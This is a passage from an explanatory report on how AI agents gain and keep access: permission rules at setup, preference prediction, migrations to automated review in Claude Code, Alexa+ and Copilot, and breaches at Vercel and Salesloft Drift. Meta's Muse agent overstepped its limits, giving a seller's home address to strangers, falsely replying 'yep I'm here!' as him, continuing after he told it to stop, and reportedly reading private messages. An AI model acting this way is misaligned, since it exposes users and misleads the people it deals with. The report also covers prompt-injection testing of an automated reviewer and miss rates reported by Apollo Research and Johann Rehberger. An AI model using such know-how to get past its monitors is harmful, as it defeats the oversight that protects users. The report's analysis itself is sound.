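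Yan's rule screen avoided most of the problems that earlier studies found in setup flows. It preselected nothing, used plain language and explained what each option would do. Participants made an active choice just after thinking about eight concrete examples. People would rarely give a real setup flow this much attention, yet four out of five rules still left the decision for later. Removing manipulative defaults can make people's choices more deliberate without leading them to set firmer limits.

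In the rules group, people approved most of the overreach during the day, after they had finished setup. This complicates the claim that agents gain most of their power during setup. But the simulated assistant was already connected to email, banking and other services, and the rules governed only what it could do with that access.

Even a firm rule needs software that can tell which tools it covers. Yan built a version in which a language model categorizes each tool by reading its description. In a test on 120 tools, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending the uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. The experiment with participants avoided this problem by categorizing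 every action by hand, so a real product might block less than the 39.6% in the study.

### Why did the rules group approve more?

People in the rules group saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask". Anyone who strongly objected to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never" and avoid the prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer it. This selection could inflate the approval rate. To limit its effect, the last column of the table below counts every action that didn't reach a prompt as a refusal, even those that an "allow" rule let through.

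| Overreach action | Approved every action | Automated review | Rules, people who saw the prompt | Rules, all 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% | 54% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% | 49% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% | 43% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% | 43% |
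| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% | 49% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% | 54% |

Even on this assumption, the rules group approved each of the seven actions more often than either of the other groups did, though the gap was tiny for the airport call and the bank transactions. Selection may therefore explain up to about half of the gap in approval rates between the rules group and the people who approved everything.

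Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it had fewer participants. These later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones. But they don't explain the result, because when Yan analysed only the initial randomised sample, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the people who approved everything (95% interval 10 to 40) and 19 points less than those with automated review (4 to 34).

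That sample had only 16 people in the rules group, against 34 and 44 in the others. An even random split would rarely produce groups this unequal. The analysis covered only people who finished, so if more people dropped out of the rules group, those who stayed may have been unusually agreeable.

People who have set rules might also examine each prompt less carefully because they feel already protected. If this were the main reason, they would probably have reported feeling more in control than the others did, but all three groups reported high control, with no reliable difference. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the groups were small and the question was about control in general, not whether people thought their rules had already filtered out the bad actions.

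Approval fatigue is a less likely explanation, since the people who saw the most prompts also refused the most overreach. Yan's data don't show what caused the difference. A follow-up could randomly assign some people to set rules in advance, then have everyone answer all seven overreach prompts. Any difference in approvals would then have to come from setting the rules.

The results also depend on what counts as overreach. Nearly everyone approved the airport call, and many people might want an assistant to offer it. Approving something outside the original task isn't necessarily a mistake, so the 148 actions that ran can't all be counted as harms. The lack of real consequences may also have made people more relaxed about the lounge pass.

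### Predicting choices from earlier ones

If people won't commit to general rules, software could try to infer their preferences from their individual decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what information it could share with various services. Participants could choose to share or withhold each item either permanently or only in the present case.

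The researchers then gave a language model some of each person's past decisions and details such as age and attitude to privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar decisions and suggested what those people would have chosen. Together, the model and the program predicted 85.1% of the remaining decisions correctly.

That figure covers only permanent decisions, which people were willing to make in advance. On average, participants chose a permanent option for about 45% of requests. The model's task was therefore easier than predicting what people want in cases they would rather decide one at a time, and most of Yan's rules were for such cases.

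The test data also contained far more permissions than refusals, so a program that always shared the data would have been right 69% of the time. With no past decisions to learn from, the model was right 66.9% of the time, though unlike that program it withheld some of what people wanted to keep private. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. A new agent has the least history to learn from during setup, when it receives much of its access.

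Even with the full history, the model shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said never to share it. It was much more accurate (94.4%) when it answered only if it was confident, but it then covered just 25.9% of requests. The rest would go back to the user, as under an "ask" rule.

The model's generalisations were least accurate for people whose choices varied between areas of life. One participant readily shared data about travel, health and the smart home, but usually refused to share data about finance, shopping and social life. The model predicted this person's choices correctly only 49% of the time, because it wrongly applied patterns from one set of topics to the other. Its average accuracy was about 70% for the fifth of users it predicted worst, compared with almost 98% for the fifth it predicted best. Even with an average accuracy of 85%, the model could therefore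 give poor protection to the people who draw the sharpest distinctions.

A more basic problem with learning from people's choices is that the choices may be mistakes. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need, participants who wrongly believed the data was necessary shared it 78% of the time. A model that predicted these users' choices perfectly would make the same errors for them more quickly and without asking them.

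### Preferences in the user's own words

Users could also describe what they want in a sentence or two at setup. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues collected 307 such statements from smartphone users, along with 14,682 decisions about app permissions. Some users wrote that they were very concerned about privacy, while others gave more specific preferences, such as sharing location only for navigation. Language models then made the same kinds of decisions, with and without the person's statement.

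Without a person's statement, the models matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of the tasks, but matched some individuals' choices as little as 27% of the time. Adding the statement improved predictions for many of these people, especially the most privacy-conscious, but made them worse for others. It helped less when people's statements were vague or didn't match their own decisions. Following the statements strictly could also be less safe, because people tended to grant more access than they needed to.

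When a model and a user disagreed, the researchers showed the user the model's decision and its reasons. Users then preferred the model's choice 49% of the time. Some had probably missed something the first time, which would make their original decisions a poor guide to their preferences. But a fluent explanation can also lead people to abandon a sound decision, and this comparison can't show which happened.

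### From one decision to a general rule

A more direct approach is to turn a single decision into a rule for similar cases. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing permission designs, including an assistant that makes such rules. The researchers tested six designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. According to Yan, the tests showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. No design did best everywhere, but the researchers found that user input could significantly improve privacy and security.

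*Janus* gives an example that helps explain why one decision may not generalise. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and the agent has to decide whether to forward them. The sender might be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user knows which. If the user approves a cousin's request and the agent makes a general rule about sharing family events from that approval, a stranger who asks later will get the details too. A rule limited to the cousin's address would be safer, but it would save the user very few prompts.

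Michael and Roesner criticise two other proposals for assuming that a one-time decision applies to all future circumstances. The tests in *Janus* support that criticism, but they used simulated users, so they can't show how often real people would accept an overly broad rule or notice that it had gone wrong.

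## What happens when existing users are moved to a new agent or default?

Omar, who works with Ruth, installed Tern a year before she did. It still asked for approval before every action then, and he gave it full access to his mailbox on that understanding. If Tern's maker now moves him to automated review, his OAuth grant will cover the same scopes, but Tern will be able to delete mail without his approval, even though nobody has asked him to extend the grant.

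That is a changed default within one product. A maker can also replace an older product with an agent, as Amazon has been doing with Alexa. People originally agreed to a simpler product, and the new one can help or harm them in more ways. In an import, people bring data, passwords, memories or permission rules into an agent from another program. They gave that program the material for a different purpose, and the agent may use it in ways the old program couldn't.

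### Claude Code's switch to automated review

In March 2026, Anthropic added automated review to Claude Code, called "auto mode". Users had to turn it on themselves, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the starting mode for new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August. The effect on existing users depended on their settings:

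- People who had never chosen a default mode got a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in automated review.
- People who had chosen another mode might see a one-time question asking whether they wanted to switch. If they declined, their setting stayed as it was.
- People with a pinned default, or one set by their Team administrator, saw no change.
- Enterprise customers, and developers who reach Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider, still had to opt in.

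This respected the choices people had actually made, but it moved everyone who had accepted manual approval by default, including those who liked it and saw no reason to change the setting. In a terminal, they see a notice once, at the top of the first affected session. In the code editor VS Code, the notice is a card that stays until they dismiss it. Few Android users read the permission list before installing an app, so many people probably miss a single notice in a terminal too.

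By late November, the exemption for enterprise customers had ended, and Anthropic listed automated review as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan and provider in current versions of Claude Code. The exception is organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the main American health privacy law. Their sessions still start in manual approval.

On 22 October, Anthropic said that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organisations. Claude's chat app asked for approval by default when Michael and Roesner tested it in June, but that result may already be out of date.

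Less evidence supports the extension to other apps. Anthropic notes that the safety data it published in August are specific to Claude Code. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their work after a mistake, but users can't undo sending an email.

In a terminal, users can switch back from automated review to manual approval with one key combination, but the next session starts in automated review again unless they also change the default. After they switch back, Anthropic keeps offering them automated review by adding the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode" to prompts for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Strahilevitz's symmetry principle would require Anthropic to offer people in automated review a return to manual approval just as often.

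The switch affects clarifying questions as well as permission prompts. In automated review, Claude Code encourages the model to keep working instead of stopping to ask, unless the user's instructions explicitly call for questions. A user may therefore lose some chances to explain what they want, as well as chances to refuse particular actions.

### Rules that would have bypassed the reviewer

Many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing commands long before August. Anthropic reported that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It said 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything on the computer that its user can. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told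 Claude not to ask again about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

These figures are evidence against the claim that agents receive their widest permissions in setup and migration flows. At least among programmers, many of the widest permissions came from users who loosened the settings themselves, presumably because they were tired of permission prompts.

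The migration's effect depended on how users had been running their agents. Automated review removed a human check on most actions for users who had been reading every prompt, but accepting the switch added a check for users whose agents had been running everything unreviewed.

Old permission rules were a problem because Claude Code applies them before the automated reviewer sees an action. If a developer had once allowed all Python commands and Anthropic had carried that rule over, the reviewer would never have seen the developer's Python commands, including the dangerous ones.

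Anthropic sets aside rules that would let Claude run arbitrary code. These include rules that give blanket access to the shell, allow every command for an interpreter, or let Claude start other agents without review. Narrow rules, such as one for running a project's tests, stay in force. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of dangerous rules is a best effort and will "inevitably be incomplete".

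Automated review sets a rule aside but leaves it in the settings file, and the rule applies again as soon as the user leaves that mode. A developer who switches to manual approval to be more careful may therefore get less protection, because the restored rule lets Python commands run without review by a person or a model.

Anthropic treats prohibitions differently. A rule that forbids an action blocks it in every mode, and a rule that requires a prompt still produces one in automated review. Limits that a user states only in conversation are less secure. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that Claude shouldn't upload code to a shared repository, the reviewer takes this into account by rereading the conversation. But the software shortens long conversations to save space, and Anthropic warns that this can remove the instruction.

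### How strong is the safety case?

Anthropic bases its argument for the new default partly on its study of 1,053 testers and partly on data from actual use. In the usage data, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was more common in flagged sessions with manual approval (6.3%) than in flagged sessions with automated review (2.4%), but users had chosen their own mode.

The sample was also limited to accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A model, not a person, graded how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it.

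The ranking would reverse if the safety systems flagged sessions with automated review more than 2.6 times as often as those with manual approval. For example, if they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, the flagged harmful sessions would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automated ones, a slightly worse result for automated review. These flagging rates are invented, because Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the real ones.

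The manual sessions may also have included commands that an old rule allowed without a prompt. About half of terminal users had such rules, so part of the comparison could be between automated review and no review.

Anthropic also commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an agent in material it reads, such as a web page. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models with automated review on. However, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks turned off, so the test provides very little evidence about what the reviewer adds.

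A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is more informative about the reviewer. Apollo inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do by itself, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

Fixed sets of attacks also don't measure how well the reviewer stops someone who studies it and looks for a way around it. In late August, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on automated review that, by Rehberger's account, worked about 80% of the time. This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

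When Anthropic first announced the new default, Willison accepted that automated review is better than asking people to click OK every few steps. But he pointed out that it had missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm, which protects people even when a reviewer makes a mistake.

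Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. Agents that don't wait for approval can work for hours, and the company reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted automated review ship about 25% more code changes. These users chose the mode, so they may have been more productive anyway.

There is decent evidence that automated review is safer than a user approving prompts without paying attention, but it is much less convincing for users who read their prompts carefully. Anthropic still wants a person to review high-stakes changes, and a user who missed the notice may not realise that they now have to arrange this themselves.

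### Alexa and Google Assistant

People who bought an Alexa speaker years ago got a voice assistant for fairly simple requests. Its successor, Alexa+, is an agent built on large language models. According to Amazon (2026), it can order takeaway, reserve restaurant tables, book rides, arrange home repairs and remember the context of a conversation over days. Members of Prime, Amazon's subscription programme, get it free in the United States, while others pay $19.99 a month for full use.

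In January 2026, Prime members reported that Amazon was automatically upgrading them to Alexa Plus. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) describes a message announcing the upgrade, with a confirmation email to follow once it was complete. Members couldn't refuse in advance, but afterwards they could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa Plus". TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* quotes the message's promise that the upgrade "won't require any action from you". This is convenient for people who want the upgrade, but it also means that members get it without deciding to.

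Users can return to the old Alexa with a spoken command, which is much easier than finding the right page in an account's settings. One user complained that a flood of adverts after switching back drove them to return to Alexa+. A single complaint isn't enough to show that Amazon makes life harder for people who leave Alexa+, but the possibility would be easy to investigate. Other users disliked Alexa+'s new voices or slower responses, and one couldn't get it to read Kindle books aloud. Another objected mainly to "all the non-consent".

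Both articles rely on Reddit discussions, where annoyed customers are likely to be overrepresented. Amazon, by contrast, says that customers interact with Alexa+ more than twice as much as with the old assistant. But it published this after a trial that people had to ask to join, and people keen enough to ask for Alexa+ are a poor guide to how members feel about receiving it unasked.

The upgrade also affects people who never received the message. Amazon provides Alexa+ to a member's whole household, so a flatmate or child who talks to the kitchen speaker may get the new assistant without warning.

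Alexa+ can do more than its predecessor, but it is less clear how much access it gains from the upgrade itself. Booking a ride, for example, might first require the user to connect a taxi account. If so, the automatic upgrade only makes a later grant possible. If Alexa+ can instead spend money using payment details Amazon already holds, the upgrade itself expands what an old grant allows, as in Omar's case.

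Google announced in March 2025 that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most phones, and later extended the changeover into 2026. It planned to withdraw Google Assistant from those phones. Once that happens, users who dislike Gemini can stop using it but can't switch back.

### Copilot in Microsoft 365

Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans and raised their prices. It made the change in Australia in October 2024 and worldwide in January 2025. The plans include Word, Excel, the email program Outlook and online file storage.

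Stanciuc (2026) explains in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* that subscribers first got Copilot at no extra cost for the rest of their current term. At renewal, when Copilot was already part of their product, Microsoft moved them to a more expensive plan unless they opted out.

Subscribers could have kept their existing features at the old price, without Copilot, on a "Classic" plan. Australia's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Microsoft in October 2025 over how it had communicated this option. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft sent two emails and published a blog post that presented only two options, to pay more or to cancel. The Classic plan appeared only after a subscriber had selected "Cancel subscription" and continued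 to the next page. About 2.7 million people with automatic renewal were affected.

If the court accepts this account, the design is a good example of the dark pattern known as obstruction. It would also be unusually effective, because people who want to keep Word have no reason to start cancelling their subscription. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately concealed the cheaper plan to keep more people on the expensive ones.

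The annual price of the Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. If all 2.7 million subscribers had renewed for a year at the higher prices, they would have paid an extra A$108 million to A$135 million. The true figure must be lower, because some people cancelled or found the Classic plan.

Shortly after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds. "In hindsight, we could have been clearer", the company said in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Knowing how many subscribers accepted would give a rough minimum for how many hadn't wanted the more expensive plan, because some who didn't want it will never claim the refund.

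Despite the apology, Microsoft is contesting the case and has filed its defence, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks. Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled by late July 2026.

Regulators elsewhere have responded differently to similar changes. In June 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation into whether Microsoft gave customers fragmented information and moved them to a more expensive plan by default. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation the following month. In *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA says it has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate a complaint about the same practice,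 according to Gelling's *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator* (2025).

These cases concern prices and disclosure. None of the regulators alleges that Copilot gained access to documents it shouldn't have read, so the cases are only indirect evidence about agents' power. But they show how a company can use subscription renewals to add an AI assistant to the programs where people keep their letters and accounts, without most subscribers doing anything.

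### Importing passwords, memories and instructions

A routine import of browser data can extend an agent's access. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, for instance, new users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their previous browser. People save passwords so that a browser can fill them in, but in a browser with an agent, signing in to an account with one of those passwords can also let the agent work in that account.

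Memory carries over similarly when a new dot starts with what ChatGPT remembers. If someone told ChatGPT about an illness to get a clearer explanation of a test result, that information may now influence what an agent decides to do.

Instructions can move between agents without an import screen. Many programmers keep a file called AGENTS.md in a project's folder to tell coding agents how to work there. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar announced that Claude Code would start using this file in folders that lack CLAUDE.md, its own equivalent (Willison, *6 posts tagged “thariq-shihipar”*, 2026). The change came with a software update, so a developer may never have decided that Claude should follow instructions written for another agent.

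Reusing an existing instruction file is usually helpful, since people don't have to write it twice. But the effect of an instruction depends on how the resulting actions are reviewed. Suppose a developer wrote an AGENTS.md file for an agent that asked before every upload, and the file tells agents to upload finished work to the project's shared repository. In automated review, Claude can normally upload to that repository without asking, so the developer's colleagues might receive unfinished code that the developer would have held back.

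### Notice, refusal and return

The table compares the main cases. The entry for Microsoft describes what the ACCC alleges.

| Case | Notice | When people could refuse | Way back | What grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, no mode chosen | One notice in the product | By setting a mode in the week before, or after the switch | One key combination per session, or a changed setting | Actions that run without a person's approval |
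| Claude Code, other mode chosen | One-time question for some users | Before any switch | None needed if they declined | Nothing, unless they agreed |
| Alexa+ | A message before and an email after | After the switch | A spoken command | Abilities such as ordering and booking |
| Microsoft 365 in Australia | Two emails and a blog post | Before renewal, but only by starting to cancel | The Classic plan, for a limited time | An AI assistant in existing apps, and the price |

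The Claude Code and Alexa+ cases support the claim that makers can expand an agent's power for many existing users at once, without those users thinking much about it. In both cases, the clear change is in what the agent may do or who reviews it. There is no good evidence that either company connected an agent to a new outside account without the user's involvement.

Letting users switch back afterwards is also a poor substitute for letting them refuse beforehand, even when switching back takes a few seconds. In the search engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many people who were paid to switch to Bing were still using it two months later, some because they preferred it and others out of inertia. So if most users stay with a new agent, the company can't tell from that alone whether they like it.

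## What happens to an agent's access after setup?

Programmers' settings look quite different after hundreds of sessions than they did on the first day, so setup doesn't decide how much power their agents have.

### Programmers loosen a cautious default

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code sessions by how much experience the user had. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

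Some of this rise may come from heavy users who wanted the agent to run unsupervised from the beginning, rather than from people changing their habits. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later. To reach 750 sessions by then, a user had to start about five a day, weekends included. Following the same users from their first session to their 750th would settle the question.

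*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) gives some reason to think that individual developers change how much they let an agent do without asking. Zup's internal agent has one mode that asks before every edit and command and another that rarely interrupts. The team saw developers start in the first mode to learn how the agent behaved, then move to the second as they became more confident, although nothing in the software pushed them to switch.

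In settings data from June 2026, nearly half of terminal users had a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

These figures put an upper limit on *s*, the share of users who keep whatever default they are given. At some point, 62% had turned off the checks or told Claude not to ask again about a shell command, so at most 38% left the cautious default unchanged. The limit for the permission mode itself is higher, because clicking "don't ask again" once is a small change. The limit also applies only to a default that keeps interrupting people, and users may keep a quieter one longer. Claude Code now starts in automated review, so Anthropic could test this by counting how many users switch back to manual approval.

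Loosening an agent's settings after setup can be reasonable. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while staff interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Someone who has watched an agent do good work for months knows more about it than they did at setup, so a later decision to trust it may be better informed than the original one.

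Anthropic also argues that experienced users supervise Claude by interrupting it instead of approving its actions. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. But people's reasons for interrupting had little to do with access. They most often did it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting also can't undo some actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

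Another option is to check the result afterwards, as 52% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues do, but this checking may loosen too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds that reviewers' approval rate for code changes proposed by AI agents rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their experience. The changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. When the researchers modelled 343 reviewers separately, the rise followed each person's experience much more closely than the date, which makes better agents a less likely explanation. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents more suitable work.

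The usage data are therefore further evidence against the claim about setup, at least for programmers who start with a cautious default. But these users changed who reviews the agent's actions, not which accounts it can reach. It is unclear how far the pattern extends to people like Ruth, who may see fewer prompts and know less about the settings.

### Connections people forget

An old connection to a mailbox never interrupts anyone the way a prompt does, so people can easily forget it exists.

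The best evidence on whether people forget the access they have granted predates today's agents. Balash and colleagues (2022), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, surveyed 432 Google users, 52% of whom remembered connecting at least one outside app to their account. In a second survey, which checked the actual accounts of 214 of these users, 67% had at least one connected. The people who returned may have differed from those who didn't, so the 15-point gap is only a rough measure of forgetting.

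Participants worried more about apps seeing basic personal details, such as an email address, than about apps reaching their calendars, messages or stored files. Trust in Google may have made the broader access seem safer than it was. If so, even people who remember connecting an app may see little reason to remove its access.

The evidence on agents is weaker. SecurityBrief UK reports that connections between company accounts and AI software often last long after setup without central security teams noticing. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often it happens. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of what agents do, and 46% wanted a clearer view of what agents have accessed. One interviewee asked for a permanent page showing which permissions are active. Since these practitioners work with agents professionally, ordinary users probably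 find it at least as hard to keep track.

Forgotten access matters more for an agent than for most apps because the agent may keep working. If Ruth stopped opening Tern, its morning check could keep reading her mail and prevent the token from expiring from inactivity.

Even people who remember to withdraw access can't undo everything. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), University of Toronto professor Ebrahim Bagheri points out that an agent given a credit card account can take in the whole transaction history within seconds. Disconnecting the account later stops new reading, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen. Similarly, stopping ChatGPT and a dot from sharing memory doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received, though users can separately ask OpenAI to delete it. In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner found that even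 stopping future access to a folder was difficult.

An important unknown is how often early users of personal agents withdraw access. Surveys won't measure this well because people forget what they connected. Google and other account providers could count withdrawals from their own records, since they process every disconnection. The most useful figures would be the share of people who disconnect an agent within three months and the share who stop using it but leave it connected.

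### One employee's grant at Vercel

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, disclosed that an attacker had entered its internal systems. The attack began with an AI product that an employee had connected to a work account.

That product was Context.ai's office suite, released in June 2025. Its AI agents could build documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and could also act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel was not a customer. An intruder later broke into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to enter Vercel's account on Google Workspace, which holds a company's mail, calendars and files.

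The employee had no control over the security of Context.ai's own systems. The Hacker News (2026) reports that, according to the security firm Hudson Rock, malware stole a Context.ai employee's passwords in February, possibly through downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. Hudson Rock suggests that this theft may have started the chain of events, but nobody has established that it did.

Context.ai discovered the break-in in March. It hired investigators, told one affected customer and shut down the office suite, but learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken tokens. In its statement, Context.ai doesn't mention cancelling users' tokens in March. Shutting down a product doesn't alone cancel its users' tokens, because the account provider decides whether a token is valid. Someone who had stopped using the suite, or had read that it was closing, could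 therefore still have had a live connection.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. These are settings that a website's software reads while it runs, and they often contain passwords and keys for other services.

Under a second default, Vercel variables could be read back unless customers marked them as "sensitive". The attacker read unmarked variables, but Vercel found no evidence that the attacker had read marked ones. The day after disclosing the breach, Vercel announced that it was making "sensitive" the default for new variables. If it had made that change years earlier, the same stolen token would probably have done much less harm.

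Customers had to replace the exposed passwords and keys themselves. Vercel warned them that deleting their projects or even their accounts would not be enough, because a stolen key may still give access to the service it belongs to. The company first said the breach had affected a "limited subset" of customers, then later found a few more affected accounts. It closed the case on 16 October.

Both the "Allow All" detail and the suggestion that Vercel's own settings permitted such a broad grant come from Context.ai, which had an interest in sharing the blame. Vercel doesn't dispute either point in its bulletin. Neither company explains how an attacker got from a token to full control of the employee's account. The attacker might, for example, have used a token that gave access to mail to open a password reset message, but this is a guess.

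### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Attackers had already used this method on a larger scale. In 2025 they stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft, whose product Drift runs sales chats on companies' websites, and used them to enter the systems of Salesloft's customers. Yagub Rahimov, who runs Polygraf AI, told SecurityBrief UK that the attackers reached hundreds of customer environments.

Rahimov says of the Vercel case that an attacker with a valid token doesn't need a password or a second login check. The service accepts the connection because somebody already approved it. One theft from a supplier can therefore open accounts at many companies at once, even those with good security.

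Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security, quoted by The Hacker News, argues that AI agents make this worse because their makers hold many broad grants and are often young companies without mature security. Blasco's company sells security products, so he can be expected to emphasize the danger somewhat. But his argument doesn't depend on agents misbehaving, since neither theft required an agent to make a mistake.

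### Muse and the keyboard sale

In the third case, an agent caused the harm by using a permission its user had given. A few days after Meta released its Muse agent, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, asked it to handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of what followed.

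A buyer agreed on a price with Muse, thinking it was Robb, and received Robb's address. He arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was away and knew nothing about the sale. The buyer gave up after 20 minutes.

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location. When he asked Muse to deal with his Marketplace messages, he saw a choice between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He picked "Allow Always", expecting Muse to check with him before accepting an offer. After speaking to Meta, he said that choice had let Muse answer all future Marketplace messages using the information he had provided, including the address.

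Two permissions that each looked reasonable combined into a third that Robb hadn't considered. A seller might be willing to store a pickup address and to let an agent answer questions about a keyboard, without wanting the agent to send the address to strangers. Muse gave Robb a similar explanation, that it had wrongly treated the two permissions as allowing it to put the address in replies. This fits the choices Robb described, but it is only the model's own account.

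David Singleton of Meta said the company had consistently found, when it investigated similar reports, that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. That may be narrowly true of Robb's case, but it doesn't make the prompt a good one. Robb says Meta told him it would make the choice clearer.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it. By his account, it still gave the address to five people. Telling an agent to stop is the most natural way to withdraw a permission, but it apparently didn't work. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* mentions another complaint, that Muse read a technology columnist's private messages without explicit permission.

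Robb gave Muse this standing permission when he assigned it its first task on Marketplace, not when he installed it, so his case doesn't fit well with the claim about setup.

### Would tighter access have prevented the harm?

A narrower default, an expiry date and an administrator's block would each have helped in some of these cases. The answers below are partly guesswork because the companies haven't published every detail.

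| Incident | Narrower default | Expiry date | Administrator block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Probably, if the employee had kept it | Only if the grant had ended before the theft | Yes, on this route |
| Salesloft Drift | No, but it could have limited what attackers reached | Mainly at companies that no longer used Drift | Unlikely where the company had approved Drift |
| Muse | Yes, if Muse had to ask before sharing an address | No, the sale happened within days | Not available for a personal account |

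At Vercel, an administrator's block looks like the most reliable of the three. Google lets companies restrict which outside apps employees can connect to work accounts, and a rule allowing only approved apps would have stopped this grant, unless someone had approved Context.ai. A narrower default is less certain to have worked, because neither company has said whether "Allow All" was preselected, and an employee who wanted the agents to work everywhere might have chosen it anyway.

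Whether an expiry limit would have protected Vercel depends on dates that neither company has given. The employee can't have connected the product before June 2025, so the grant was at most about nine months old when Context.ai found the break-in, and a one-year limit would have made no difference. A 30-day limit would have protected Vercel if the employee had tried the product once and stopped using it, but not if they were still using it and renewing the access.

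The breach of Drift, Salesloft's sales chat, would have been harder to prevent through setup screens. A company that installs a sales chat usually wants it connected to its customer records, and an administrator may well have approved the connection after careful thought. Narrower access would have limited what the attackers could take, but the surest protection would have been better security at Salesloft, or a token that worked only from Salesloft's own servers.

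For Muse, separate permissions would have provided most of the protection needed. Meta could let an agent answer questions about a listing but require approval before it agrees to a deal or shares a home address. A permission that expired after a week would have seemed cautious but would not have helped Robb.

All three cases involved standing grants. The thefts at Vercel and Drift show why the length of a grant matters even when the agent does nothing wrong, since any token that still works can be stolen and used. But only the Vercel case clearly involves one person giving broad access at sign-up, and nobody outside the company knows how carefully that employee considered it.

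### How common are these incidents?

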